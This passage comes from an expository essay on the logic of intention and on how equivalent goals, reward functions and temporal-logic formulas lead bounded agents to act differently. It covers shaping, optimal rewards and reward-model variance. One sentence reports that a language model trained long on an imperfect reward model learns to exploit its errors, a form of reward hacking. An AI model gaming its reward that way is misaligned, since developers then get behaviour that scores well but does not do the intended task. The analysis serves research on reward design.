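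In a standard possible-worlds logic, an agent intends whatever is true at all the worlds where its intentions succeed. If a dental patient is sure that a filling will hurt, and we count only worlds that fit the patient's beliefs, the filling hurts in all of them, so the patient counts as intending the pain. Logicians call this the side-effect problem. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, gave a formalism in which agents need not intend every side effect they foresee, and they meant their principles to serve as specifications for artificial agents. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, worked on the problem in logics of time. Konolige and Pollack (1993), in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, abandoned the standard kind of modal logic that most other researchers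 used.

Closure under entailment is harder to defend for intention than for knowledge. A perfect reasoner would know everything its knowledge entails, so for knowledge the principle can at least describe an ideal. But a perfect reasoner would also foresee more side effects of its actions than anyone else, and there is no reason it should intend them all.

Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that closure under equivalence must also be rejected. They distinguish two reasons why someone may not intend a consequence. The person may not know about it, like a vegan who has never heard of cysteine and so doesn't intend to avoid it. Or they may believe they have no control over it, as in the paper's two main examples.

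- A patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and has a 50% chance of losing them with it. By agreeing to treatment he intends to save his teeth with a 50% chance. He doesn't intend to lose them with a 50% chance.
- A citizen intends to pay her taxes. The monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies, so her taxes are paid exactly when her paid taxes go on ceremonies. She knows this, but doesn't intend to fund the ceremonies.

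The patient controls whether his chances improve but not the risk that remains, just as the citizen controls whether she pays but not what the monarch does next.

The tax example is only an environmental equivalence, in the terms used for the keypad, because it would not hold under a thriftier monarch. The dental example is closer to a logical equivalence, because it assumes only that the teeth are either saved or lost and that the two chances add up to one.

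Earlier logics could block closure under equivalence, but not for this reason. Khaitovich and Özgün mention one that requires an agent to be aware of what it intends, but the patient is well aware of the pain. Another restricts agents to descriptions they can grasp, but the patient can grasp both. A third lets the modeller choose the rules by which one intention leads to another, so it can block almost any inference, including the reasonable one from intending p and intending q to intending both.

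### Decision problems as partitions

Beddor and Goldstein, in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention* (2023), start from the idea that an intention answers the question of what to do. They model this question as a decision problem, which divides the possible worlds into cells, one for each course of action under consideration. A proposition is defined on the decision problem if it is a union of cells.

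An agent intends p if and only if p is defined on the agent's decision problem and true at every world where the agent's intentions succeed.

The main example is Carol, who intends to get drunk and expects a hangover. She is deciding whether to buy alcohol and whether to drink it, so her decision problem has four cells: buy and drink, buy without drinking, drink without buying, and do neither. "Carol drinks" is a union of two of these cells, but "Carol gets a hangover" is not a union of cells, provided that hangovers and drinking don't coincide exactly. So she doesn't intend the hangover, although she has one in every world where her plan succeeds.

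Carol can't ignore the means to her end in the same way. If she intends to get drunk and believes that she must buy alcohol first, she is irrational unless she also intends to buy it. Beddor and Goldstein therefore require that if an action is defined on the decision problem, the steps that the agent believes necessary for it are defined on it too. They justify treating means and effects differently on the grounds that deliberation takes effort. Thinking about whether to buy alcohol makes Carol more likely to get drunk, but thinking about whether to have a hangover doesn't.

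But she might think about the hangover and drink anyway. If the decision problem covered everything she considers, it would define the hangover too, and she would count as intending to have one. Beddor and Goldstein suggest building the cells only from acts that she believes will help satisfy her desires overall. Buying and drinking pass this test, but the hangover doesn't.

On this definition, an agent who intends one proposition still intends every equivalent proposition. If Carol got a hangover in exactly the worlds where she drinks, "Carol gets a hangover" and "Carol drinks" would be the same set of worlds, and she would intend both.

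Beddor and Goldstein go on to refine the definition, for a different reason. With a decision problem of just two cells, "ski at Zermatt and Chamonix" and "don't ski at both", someone could intend to ski at both resorts without intending to ski at Chamonix. They fix this by giving each sentence a subject matter, which is also a partition:

- A simple sentence p divides the worlds into those where p is true and those where it is false.
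- "Not φ" has the same subject matter as φ.
- "φ and ψ" and "φ or ψ" both divide the worlds by the answers to φ and ψ together.

An agent can now intend φ only if every cell in the subject matter of φ is a union of cells in its decision problem. The subject matter of "the parcel is on the shelf" has two cells, and adding the idle clause about the lift gives it four. If a robot is deciding only where to put the parcel, its decision problem does not distinguish between states of the lift, so the shorter goal meets the condition but the longer one does not.

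Khaitovich and Özgün show that the refinement doesn't help with the tax example. If "the taxes are paid" and "the paid taxes go on ceremonies" are both simple sentences and are true in the same worlds, they produce the same partition, so the citizen must intend both or neither.

In another of their examples, a clerk is choosing from 48 train tickets. A customer asks for train (2;13), which leaves from platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk knows the system and intends to hand over that ticket, but isn't thinking about platforms or times. On Beddor and Goldstein's theory, the clerk must also intend to hand over a ticket for platform 2, because any division of the worlds by train also divides them by platform.

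### Decision problems without cells

Khaitovich and Özgün's remedy is to stop identifying a decision problem with a partition. In their logic, problems are basic objects with no internal structure. Any two problems a and b can combine into a larger one, written a ⊕ b, and a is part of b if a ⊕ b = b. A function s gives each sentence the set of problems that it at least partly solves:

- s(p), for a simple sentence p, can be any set of problems, as long as it includes every larger problem that has one of its members as a part.
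- s(not φ) = s(φ).
- s(φ or ψ) contains the problems that are in both s(φ) and s(ψ).
- s(φ and ψ) contains every a ⊕ b where a is in s(φ) and b is in s(ψ).

At each world w, the agent has a set R(w) of worlds where its intentions succeed and a problem f(w) that it is trying to solve. Then

the agent intends φ at w if and only if φ is true at every world in R(w), and f(w) is in s(φ).

We can adapt the formal counterexample to the tax case. Let a be the problem of what to do about one's tax bill, b the problem of how to spend public money, and c = a ⊕ b. Let s("the taxes are paid") be {a, c} and s("the paid taxes go on ceremonies") be {b, c}. Both sentences are true at every world in R(w). The citizen is trying to solve a, so she intends to pay her taxes but doesn't intend to fund ceremonies. If she were also the monarch's treasurer, her problem might be c, and she would intend both.

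Several sensible principles still hold. An agent never intends both φ and not-φ, and it intends "φ and ψ" exactly when it intends φ and intends ψ. It also intends any known consequence of its intentions that bears on the problem it is solving.

The redundant clause now affects what an agent intends. An agent intends "the lift is working or it is not" exactly when the state of the lift is part of the problem it is working on. So a robot that intends the shorter parcel goal also intends the longer one if it is dealing with the lift too.

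### Whether the door rules come apart

The repaired logic cannot separate the two door rules. In this logic, "if p then q" means "not p, or q", so the shut rule becomes "the alarm is not on, or the door is shut". The silence rule is built from the same two simple sentences, with two extra "not"s. By the clauses for "not" and "or", each rule partly solves exactly the problems that "the alarm is on" and "the door is shut" both partly solve. The rules are also true in the same worlds, so the robot intends both or neither. The same holds for any two equivalent sentences built from the same simple ones, which is Bjerring and Skipper's objection again.

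The informal appeal to control seems to do better. Suppose the robot can shut the door but can't silence the alarm. It would be natural to say that it intends the door to be shut if the alarm is on, and doesn't intend the alarm to be off if the door is open. Under the logic, however, if the alarm isn't part of the robot's problem, neither rule is in range, so the robot intends neither. That seems wrong, because people often form intentions that depend on things outside their control, such as intending to take an umbrella if it rains.

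Nothing in the logic derives s from what an agent can actually do. Khaitovich and Özgün list a formal account of control as future work. Until there is one, the modeller has to decide which sentences solve which problems, and could even separate the door rules by treating each as a simple sentence with its own set of problems. This would only record the difference, as an arbitrary awareness set does. (*Guises and Perspectives* (2026) sketches a logic in which intentions depend on proof paths, which might separate the rules less arbitrarily.)

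I think it is more accurate to say that the robot intends both rules under either wording, but that the wording changes how it plans to satisfy them.

"The door is shut" and "the alarm is off" are not equivalent, so the logic can distinguish these plans. The access table, rather than the logic, explains why the wording changes the plan, because the robot remembers the fire under only one of the wordings.

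### Whether such an agent is irrational

An agent that knows two goals are equivalent and still treats them differently may be making a mistake, depending on what it does differently.

The taxpayer makes no mistake, because she ranks her options just as she would if she intended both things, and she still pays. Her intentions matter when circumstances change. If the monarch cancelled the ceremonies, someone who had intended to fund them might look for another way to do it, but she would not. A robot that intended everything it knew to be equivalent to its goal would be worse than one that intended only the goal, because it might start protecting its own side effects.

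This defence works best for equivalences that can fail. If logic guarantees that two goals match, no change in circumstances can satisfy one without the other. Treating them differently can then affect only how the agent goes about the task, such as whether the robot makes a trip to look at the lift. Such a trip is a mistake if the expected gain doesn't justify the effort.

Elga and Rayo's theory gives a more exact test for lapses of attention. The robot that silences the alarm is doing the best it can with the information available at that moment, which may be rational by everyday standards. But if searching its log would have taken less than 0.8 units and it didn't search, it chose badly even by the probabilities it was using.

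The objection is strongest when the agent has both descriptions in mind and still prefers one to the other. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some preferences of this kind, in which someone prefers A to B and B to C while knowing that A and C are the same outcome under different descriptions. In *José Luis Bermúdez, Frame it again*, a review of Bermúdez's 2020 book, Ivanković gives the standard reply that people with cyclical preferences can be exploited. Suppose someone has C and would pay £1 to swap it for B, and another £1 to swap B for A. After both trades, they have the outcome they started with and £2 less, and a trader can repeat the process by describing it as C again.

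Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, argue that Bermúdez conflates preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. This seems right, and it applies to the robot at the door. One wording may draw the robot's attention to keeping a fire contained, and the other to keeping the building quiet. The robot can have a reason to care about each, but it has to weigh them against each other to decide what to do. Once it has weighed them, it has no further reason to shut the door under one wording and silence the alarm under the other.

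## Reward functions with the same optimal policy and different results

The goals discussed so far were sentences, but many AI systems pursue a reward function instead. Reinforcement learning researchers have worked out which reward functions are equivalent for an agent that plans without limit. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead, or is still learning, can behave very differently under two equivalent reward functions.

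The setting is the Markov decision process described earlier. We write s for the agent's current state, a for its action, s′ for the next state and R for the reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the rewards are R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, the agent's total, called its return, is

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

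### Rewards that cancel out

Suppose a robot earns 5 points when it puts a parcel on a shelf and nothing before that. If it learns by trial and error, it may wander for a long time without earning anything. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

Shaping can change the task by accident. Klassen (2016), in a presentation also called *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point. In Klassen's small version, which has no discounting, the agent loses 1 point for each move, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns a bonus of 3 for each move towards it. One move forward and one back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that goes back and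 forth forever earns more than one that reaches the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. Give every state a score Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for each move

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The optimal policies stay the same whatever potential we choose. The reason is that nearly all the additions cancel:

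1. Over several steps, the discounted additions are [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …
2. The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes it away, and so on.
3. After T steps, only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains.
4. If the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀).

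The term −Φ(s₀) depends only on the agent's starting state, so nothing the agent does later can change it. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount. This preserves the ranking of all policies by expected return, which is more than the weakest grade of equivalence requires.

For tasks that end, the potential of every final state must be zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) mentions this condition and notes that the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training.

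Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result, that any other kind of change, except multiplying the reward by a positive number, can make a bad policy optimal unless we know more about the environment. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that its rewards, which were written by language models, don't have the required form, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. For example, a bonus given at every step can make it worthwhile to delay finishing the task.

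### A planner that stops early

The last step of the cancellation argument assumes that the agent counts all its future rewards. A planner that looks d steps ahead stops at line 3, so it compares plans by

(the discounted original rewards over d steps) + γ^d Φ(s_d) − Φ(s₀).

The planner's plans all start in the same state, so −Φ(s₀) doesn't affect which one it chooses. But γ^d Φ(s_d) depends on the last state the planner considers in each plan, so the potential acts as an estimate of that state's value.

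If the shaping potential Φ(s) equals the return that an optimal policy would earn from state s, a planner that looks only one step ahead will choose the best action every time.

A wrong judgement can trap the same planner. Suppose the robot is carrying the parcel along a corridor, and an alcove with no other exit lies just behind the wall that holds the shelf. The designer measures closeness in a straight line, and gives the alcove a potential of 10 and everywhere else a potential of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the additions are:

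| Move | Added reward |
|---|---|
| From the corridor into the alcove | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Staying in the alcove | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| From the alcove back to the corridor | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

A one-step planner in the corridor goes into the alcove to gain 9. Once inside, it can lose 1 by staying or 10 by leaving. It stays and faces the same choice at every step, so it never leaves.

An unlimited planner can calculate that the alcove is worth nothing. If it stayed forever, the losses of 1 would be discounted to 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, which add up to 9 and cancel the gain. If it went in and came straight out, the loss of 10 would be discounted to 9, which also cancels the gain. Only the 5 points for delivering the parcel affect its choice, so the optimal policy is still to go to the shelf.

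Planning slightly further ahead may not be enough to get the robot out of the alcove. Suppose the shelf is three steps away. Without shaping, the robot will set off for the shelf if it can plan three steps ahead. With shaping, going to the shelf is worth 0.9² × 5 = 4.05 and staying is worth 10 × 0.9^d, where d is the number of steps the robot plans ahead and both values leave out the −10 that the plans share. Staying is worth 4.30 when d is eight and 3.87 when d is nine, so the robot won't leave for the shelf unless it plans at least nine steps ahead.

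Chess programs search some number of moves ahead and then score the positions they reach, which is called leaf evaluation. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) prove in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* that every leaf evaluation corresponds to a potential-based reward that ranks a planner's options in the same way, and vice versa. A designer who adds a potential-based reward, even if only as a hint, is therefore choosing an evaluation function for any planner that stops early.

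### Giving a limited agent a different reward

A limited agent that does badly with a reward equivalent to the designer's might do well with one that is not equivalent. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) distinguish the designer's reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the agent's reward, which the agent tries to maximise. Most work on reinforcement learning treats the two as one. If they are separate, the designer can give the agent whichever reward function leads that particular agent to score highest on the designer's reward. Finding that function is called the optimal reward problem.

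The main test uses a simulated bird on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten. The bird learns from experience how its moves work, and chooses at random when several plans look equally good. From some positions, it must plan eight steps ahead to foresee eating a worm. A bird that plans fewer steps ahead foresees no reward from those positions and moves at random.

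Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a bonus reward of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since it last took that action in that state. The bonus is close to 1 when the bird hasn't taken the action in that state for a long time. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the best weights on eating and on the bonus. They compared this tuned reward with the designer's reward over 200 trials of 200,000 steps.

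At a planning depth of 0, the bird didn't plan, so it moved at random under either reward. At depths of 8 and above, the designer's reward already produced optimal behaviour. At the depths in between, the tuned reward did better than the designer's. At some of these depths, it improved behaviour by as much as two extra steps of planning would have.

A second test removed the limit on planning and restricted what the bird could observe. The bird could see a worm only when standing on it, and kept no record of which corridors it had checked since its last meal.

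| Agent | Worms per step | About one worm every |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 167 steps |
| Has the designer's reward | 0.0000086 | 116,000 steps |
| Has the tuned reward | 0.0745 | 13 steps |
| Unbounded, keeps track of where it has looked | 0.1153 | 9 steps |

With the designer's reward, the bird ate about 700 times less often than if it had moved at random, probably because a worm stays in place until the bird eats it. If the bird's faulty model keeps leading it back to a corridor where it once found food, it can keep checking that corridor while the worm is in another.

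The tuned reward weighted eating at 0.147 and the bonus at 0.989. This objective is not equivalent to the designer's, because an unbounded agent maximising it would give up worms whenever it could earn enough extra bonus by varying its actions. The tuned reward suits this bird because trying neglected actions makes up for its missing memory.

No potential-based reward could have produced this result. The bird in the second test plans over an unlimited horizon, so potentials based on what it observes cancel out in its calculations, even though its model of the world is wrong. Shaping can compensate for a short horizon, but the fault here was in the bird's model.

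In another test, the bird couldn't tell two neighbouring squares apart in a dark room. With the designer's reward, it repeatedly entered and left on the same side, expecting to come out on the other, and ate 0.0138 worms per step. With a tuned reward that penalised going where its predictions had been poor, it walked round the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoids the room.

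Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unbounded agent never needs a reward different from the designer's. That would fit the first test, where the tuned reward's advantage disappeared at depth 8. They built these grid worlds to expose particular limits, so the size of the gains is weak evidence of how much a tuned reward would help in other tasks. But they also found gains in a standard problem from the literature, swinging up a two-jointed arm.

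The 2011 paper examines whether general rewards can do more than leaf evaluation. A leaf evaluation scores only the state where a plan ends, whereas a general reward can also favour one route over another that ends in the same state. This doesn't help a planner whose only fault is that it stops early, because scoring each final state by its true value corrects that fault completely. But practical planners usually sample a few possible futures instead of considering them all, which introduces errors along the whole route.

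Sorg and colleagues compared agents that learned a general reward with agents that learned a leaf evaluation. They used random five-by-five mazes with eight pits, where a fifth of the agent's moves went astray and falling into a pit sent it back to the start. The planner sampled two outcomes for each action. The agents that learned a general reward came close to optimal behaviour at every planning depth tested and outperformed the others. When the leaf evaluation used the true value of each state, planning one step ahead worked better than planning three, because the longer plans accumulated more sampling error.

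### Which changes matter to which agents

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the changes to a reward that leave different kinds of policy the same. For optimal policies, a designer can change the rewards in any way that keeps the same actions best in every state. Formally, a new reward R₂ qualifies if we can assign a number Ψ(s) to each state so that, for every state and action,

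the expected value of R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) is at most Ψ(s),

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. Ψ(s) is then the best return available from s under the new reward. The condition doesn't restrict how much worse the other actions are.

Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can change the behaviour of an agent that sometimes picks suboptimal actions. A softmax, or Boltzmann-rational, agent takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(βv), where v is the action's value and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. If β is 1 and the agent has two actions, worth 1 and 0, it takes the better one with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. If we double every reward, the actions are worth 2 and 0, and the probability rises to e²/(e² + 1), or 88%.

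Skalse and colleagues prove that only two kinds of change, alone or combined, leave the softmax policy the same in a given environment. One is potential-based shaping, which lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). This doesn't affect the softmax probabilities because they depend only on the differences between those values. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

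The softmax chooser in the catalogue knows the exact long-run value of each action and errs only in choosing. The robot in the corridor always chooses what looks best but misjudges the long run. We can infer from the definitions that they are sensitive to different changes:

| Change to the reward | Optimal policies | Softmax chooser | Planner that looks d steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double it | Same | Can change | Same |
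| Add potential-based shaping | Same | Same | Can change |
| Move reward between outcomes, same average | Same | Same | Same, if it averages over all outcomes correctly |
| Make the worse actions less bad, but still worse | Same | Can change | Can change |

So there is no single list of safe rewrites for bounded agents. A designer has to know which limit the agent has.

The third kind of change also preserves only an environmental equivalence, like that of the code and the sticker at the forty doors. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, and each earns 1 point. Giving 3 points for the first and −1 for the second keeps the average at 1. But in a building where the first outcome happens 90% of the time, the new reward averages 2.6, while the old one still averages 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, a reward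 rearranged in this way can give that action any average.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies methods that infer a reward from the actions of someone pursuing it. If two rewards lead to the same policy, watching that policy can't distinguish them. For example, an expert who plans without limit would carry parcels to the shelf in the same way with or without the alcove potential. A designer who learned a reward from that expert could therefore end up with the version that traps a one-step planner.

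Skalse and colleagues note that learning algorithms don't always find an optimal policy, so they suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies. This helps when an agent learns a suboptimal policy, but it doesn't ensure that the agent learns equally well. Potential-based shaping, for example, preserves the whole order and can still change how the agent learns.

### How the potential affects learning

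Many learning agents keep a Q-value for each action in each state, which is a running estimate of the return from taking that action. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that adding the potential to an agent's initial Q-values produces the same updates as using it to shape the rewards. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about how good each state is. With enough experience the guess stops mattering, but it can affect everything the agent does before then.

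Even adding the same constant to every non-final state's potential can determine whether an agent learns in time. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) use a 25-by-25 grid and the ideal potential, which is the best return available from each state. The best actions then earn a shaped reward of exactly 0, and all others earn less. If the Q-values start at 1, every action turns out worse than its initial estimate, so the agent has to try them all, perhaps several times. If they start at −1, a poor action can look better than the ones the agent hasn't tried, so the agent repeats it. The agents that started at 1 and −1 didn't converge within 100,000 steps, while one that started at 0 converged quickly.

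Initial Q-values are hard to change when a neural network produces them, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. They tested several shifts with initial Q-values of −1, 0 and 1 in a grid task that rewarded only reaching the goal. All the shifts left the optimal policy unchanged, but the agent learned it within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched the initial Q-values.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested differently shaped rewards in 160 training runs. Their agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid while seeing only a small area around it. In one task, a line of lava with a single gap lay between the agent and the goal. The potential was minus the agent's distance from the goal, as a fraction of the distance at the start. One version measured the distance in a straight line and the other along the shortest safe path. These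 are the results for ten runs of each, with a seven-by-seven view:

| Reward during training | Final success rate | Episodes ending in lava, first 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 76% | 22.5% |
| With straight-line potential | 61% | 53.3% |
| With shortest-path potential | 93% | 28.9% |

The agent learned faster with the shortest-path potential than with the straight-line potential or the task reward alone. The advantage over the task reward alone was borderline with this view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with a five-by-five view (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential brought no detectable gain in this task, probably because straight-line distance ignores obstacles, which is also why the alcove misled the robot.

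The extra deaths follow from the rule that final states have a potential of zero. Falling into lava ends the episode, so lava has the same potential as the goal. Under the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal has a potential of about −0.5. Stepping into lava therefore adds about 0.5 to its reward, while the best step towards the goal adds about 0.12. Over a whole episode, these additions come to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never optimal. But early in training, the agent responds to the reward for each step.

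In another task, with a wall instead of lava and a five-by-five view, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned to reach the goal, while all 10 runs with the task reward alone did. The agents that failed went round in loops until time ran out. One possible cause is that a negative potential gives the agent a small reward for standing still, just as the alcove's positive potential penalised the robot for it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that standing still was penalised, but 2 of 10 runs still never learned, and they do not settle on a cause.

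These rewards are not perfectly equivalent, because episodes stop after 324 steps and a small part of the potential doesn't cancel. The remainder is at most about 4% of the largest potential, too little to explain differences of this size. For comparison, the researchers trained agents with a bonus that rewarded getting closer but did not penalise moving away, as in the cyclist experiment. No agent learned either task in any of those 20 runs.

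Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, separates two questions about a shaped reward: whether its solution still solves the original task, and whether the shaped task is easier to learn. Theory covers the first question well under stated conditions, but there is much less theory about the second. The theorem of Ng and colleagues applies only to the first.

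*Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero* (Boeckx and Neyt, 2026) applies shaping to the search in AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself and searching ahead. Boeckx and Neyt built a potential for the game Othello from seven rules of thumb, such as the value of holding corners, and used it to adjust the score of each new position in the search. This adjustment alone made training slightly slower. Training became consistently faster when the neural network also learned to predict the potential, but the advantage shrank as the program searched more. This smaller advantage fits the foraging test, where the tuned reward stopped helping once the bird could plan far enough. The score adjustment includes only the last potential difference on each path, so the earlier terms don't cancel and the 1999 theorem doesn't strictly cover the search.

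### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A separate model, the reward model, learns from people's comparisons of answers how to score them, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly.

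*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be very slow. Suppose a language model gives answers A and B about half the time each, and almost never gives answer C. One reward model scores them 1, 0.98 and −1, and another scores them 1, −0.9 and −1. Both have the same range of scores and the same ranking, with A best. But the usual training method shifts the language model towards A at a rate that depends on the gap between the scores for A and B. That gap is 0.02 under the first reward model and 1.9 under the second, so the shift is initially 95 times slower under the first.

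Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, which is how much the scores vary among the answers the language model is likely to give. They prove that if the variance is V at the start of training, raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to V^(−1/3). When V is close to zero, this time can be extremely long, no matter how accurate the reward model is.

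"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model to stand in for the true reward. The paper compressed the true scores without changing their order, which made a reward model that ranks answers perfectly but should train the language model slowly. It compared this model with five ordinary reward models, after putting all the scores on the same scale. The compressed scores had a variance of 0.111, while one ordinary model's scores had a variance of 0.630, although it ranked only 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly. Training on the compressed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did.

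In the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model increased the true reward more than training on the true reward, which had a variance of only 0.256. This advantage doesn't last, because with longer training on an imperfect reward, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall as the language model learns to exploit the errors. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The exact figures mean little because they come from only a handful of reward functions, including one built to be accurate but slow to learn from.

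Two reward models with the same ranking are equivalent here only if the sole aim is to maximise the expected score. Developers usually also penalise the language model for drifting too far from where it started. The best policy then balances score against penalty, so the gaps between scores affect which policy is best as well as how fast the model learns.

Variance also depends on which answers the language model tends to give, so the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's likely answers and nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and the one that increased true reward the most differed between language models.

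## Logical formulas turned into rewards: equivalent formulas with different scores

Designers can also write a task as a logical formula and let software turn it into a reward. Some common translations give two equivalent formulas different rewards. An agent may then act differently under the two formulas even if it has no limits, because the translation has changed its objective.

### Why designers write tasks as formulas

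Linear temporal logic suits tasks such as "eventually reach A, and always avoid B". *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) points out that it describes behaviour over time more naturally than a reward for each step does. A designer can also check the trained agent against the formula.

A formula can also remain correct when the environment changes. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) describe an agent that must reach a goal without touching a bad state. One route passes through a bad state once and then reaches the goal. The other usually reaches the goal safely, but with probability p the agent slips into a bad state and stays there forever. Only the second route can succeed, so the agent should always take it.

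Suppose the goal earns 1 point, each step in a bad state costs r points, and the discount factor is 0.8. Staying in a bad state forever costs r + 0.8r + 0.64r + … = 5r, so the second route earns more only if

r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

If p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. If p is 0.3, the left side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty works. The formula "no bad state until the goal" correctly describes the task for any value of p.

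One common way to get a reward from a formula is to build an automaton, a machine that tracks progress by processing events as they happen. For "reach A, then reach B", its state records whether the agent has reached A yet. The agent observes this state as well as its surroundings, and earns a reward when the automaton reaches certain states. The other is to calculate a robustness score, which measures how far the formula is from changing between true and false.

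### The robustness score

Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, introduced scores of this kind for checking physical systems. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, used one as a reward, with these rules:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| x is below c | c − x |
| Not φ | Minus the score of φ |
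| φ and ψ | The lower of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | The higher of the two scores |
| If φ then ψ | The score of "not φ, or ψ" |
| Always φ | The lowest score of φ at any step |
| Eventually φ | The highest score of φ at any step |

A positive score means the formula is true, and a negative score means it is false. If x is 11 and then 5, "x is below 10" scores −1 and then 5. "Eventually x is below 10" therefore scores 5, and "always x is below 10" scores −1.

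The clause about the lift changes the score even though it makes no logical difference. Let p be "the parcel is on the shelf" and q be "the lift is working". Suppose the parcel is 5 centimetres inside the shelf's edge, so p scores 5. The lift works when its battery is above 20 volts, and the battery is at 20.1, so q scores 0.1. Then "not q" scores −0.1, and "q or not q" scores 0.1. The full goal, "p and (q or not q)", therefore also scores 0.1, although the equivalent goal p scores 5.

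A robot with the longer goal can raise its score by charging the battery or by draining it to 15 volts, which stops the lift. If it drains the battery, "not q" and the whole goal then both score 5.

Suppose the robot can either place the parcel 5 centimetres in and leave the lift alone, or place it 3 centimetres in and drain the battery to 15 volts. Under the shorter goal, these options score 5 and 3, so the robot leaves the lift alone. Under the longer goal, they score 0.1 and 3, so it drains the battery. More computing power, more concepts or better attention would not change this second choice, because draining the battery earns the higher reward under the longer goal.

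### Which rewrites change the score

Most laws of propositional logic hold for the robustness score. "Not not p" and "p and p" both score the same as p. Reordering or regrouping the parts of a conjunction doesn't change its score. De Morgan's law holds, so "not (p and q)" scores the same as "not p, or not q". Distribution also holds, so "p and (q or r)" scores the same as "(p and q) or (p and r)".

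But the score violates the law of excluded middle, that "q or not q" is always true. Li and colleagues give the constant "true" the highest possible score, while "q or not q" scores only the distance of q from its threshold. A designer can run into this problem without writing an obviously redundant clause. Writing separate instructions for when the lift is working and when it isn't replaces p with "(p and q) or (p and not q)", which also scores 0.1 in the example.

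The two door rules get the same score, provided that the software treats "open" as "not shut". If "the alarm is on" scores a and "the door is shut" scores d, both the shut rule and the silence rule score the higher of −a and d. The weaker logic for impossible worlds also separated the parcel goals but not the door rules.

The score can also depend on how a designer writes a numerical condition. The equations "x = 193707721" and "761838257287 × x = 2^67 − 1" have the same solution, the keypad's code. Suppose an equation's score is the negative of the gap between its two sides. A number that is one too high scores −1 under the first equation and −761,838,257,287 under the second. If the robot has another requirement, its overall score is the lower of the two, so the choice of equation can determine which requirement it works on. Li and colleagues warn about this problem of scale and adjusted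 their scores by hand to avoid it.

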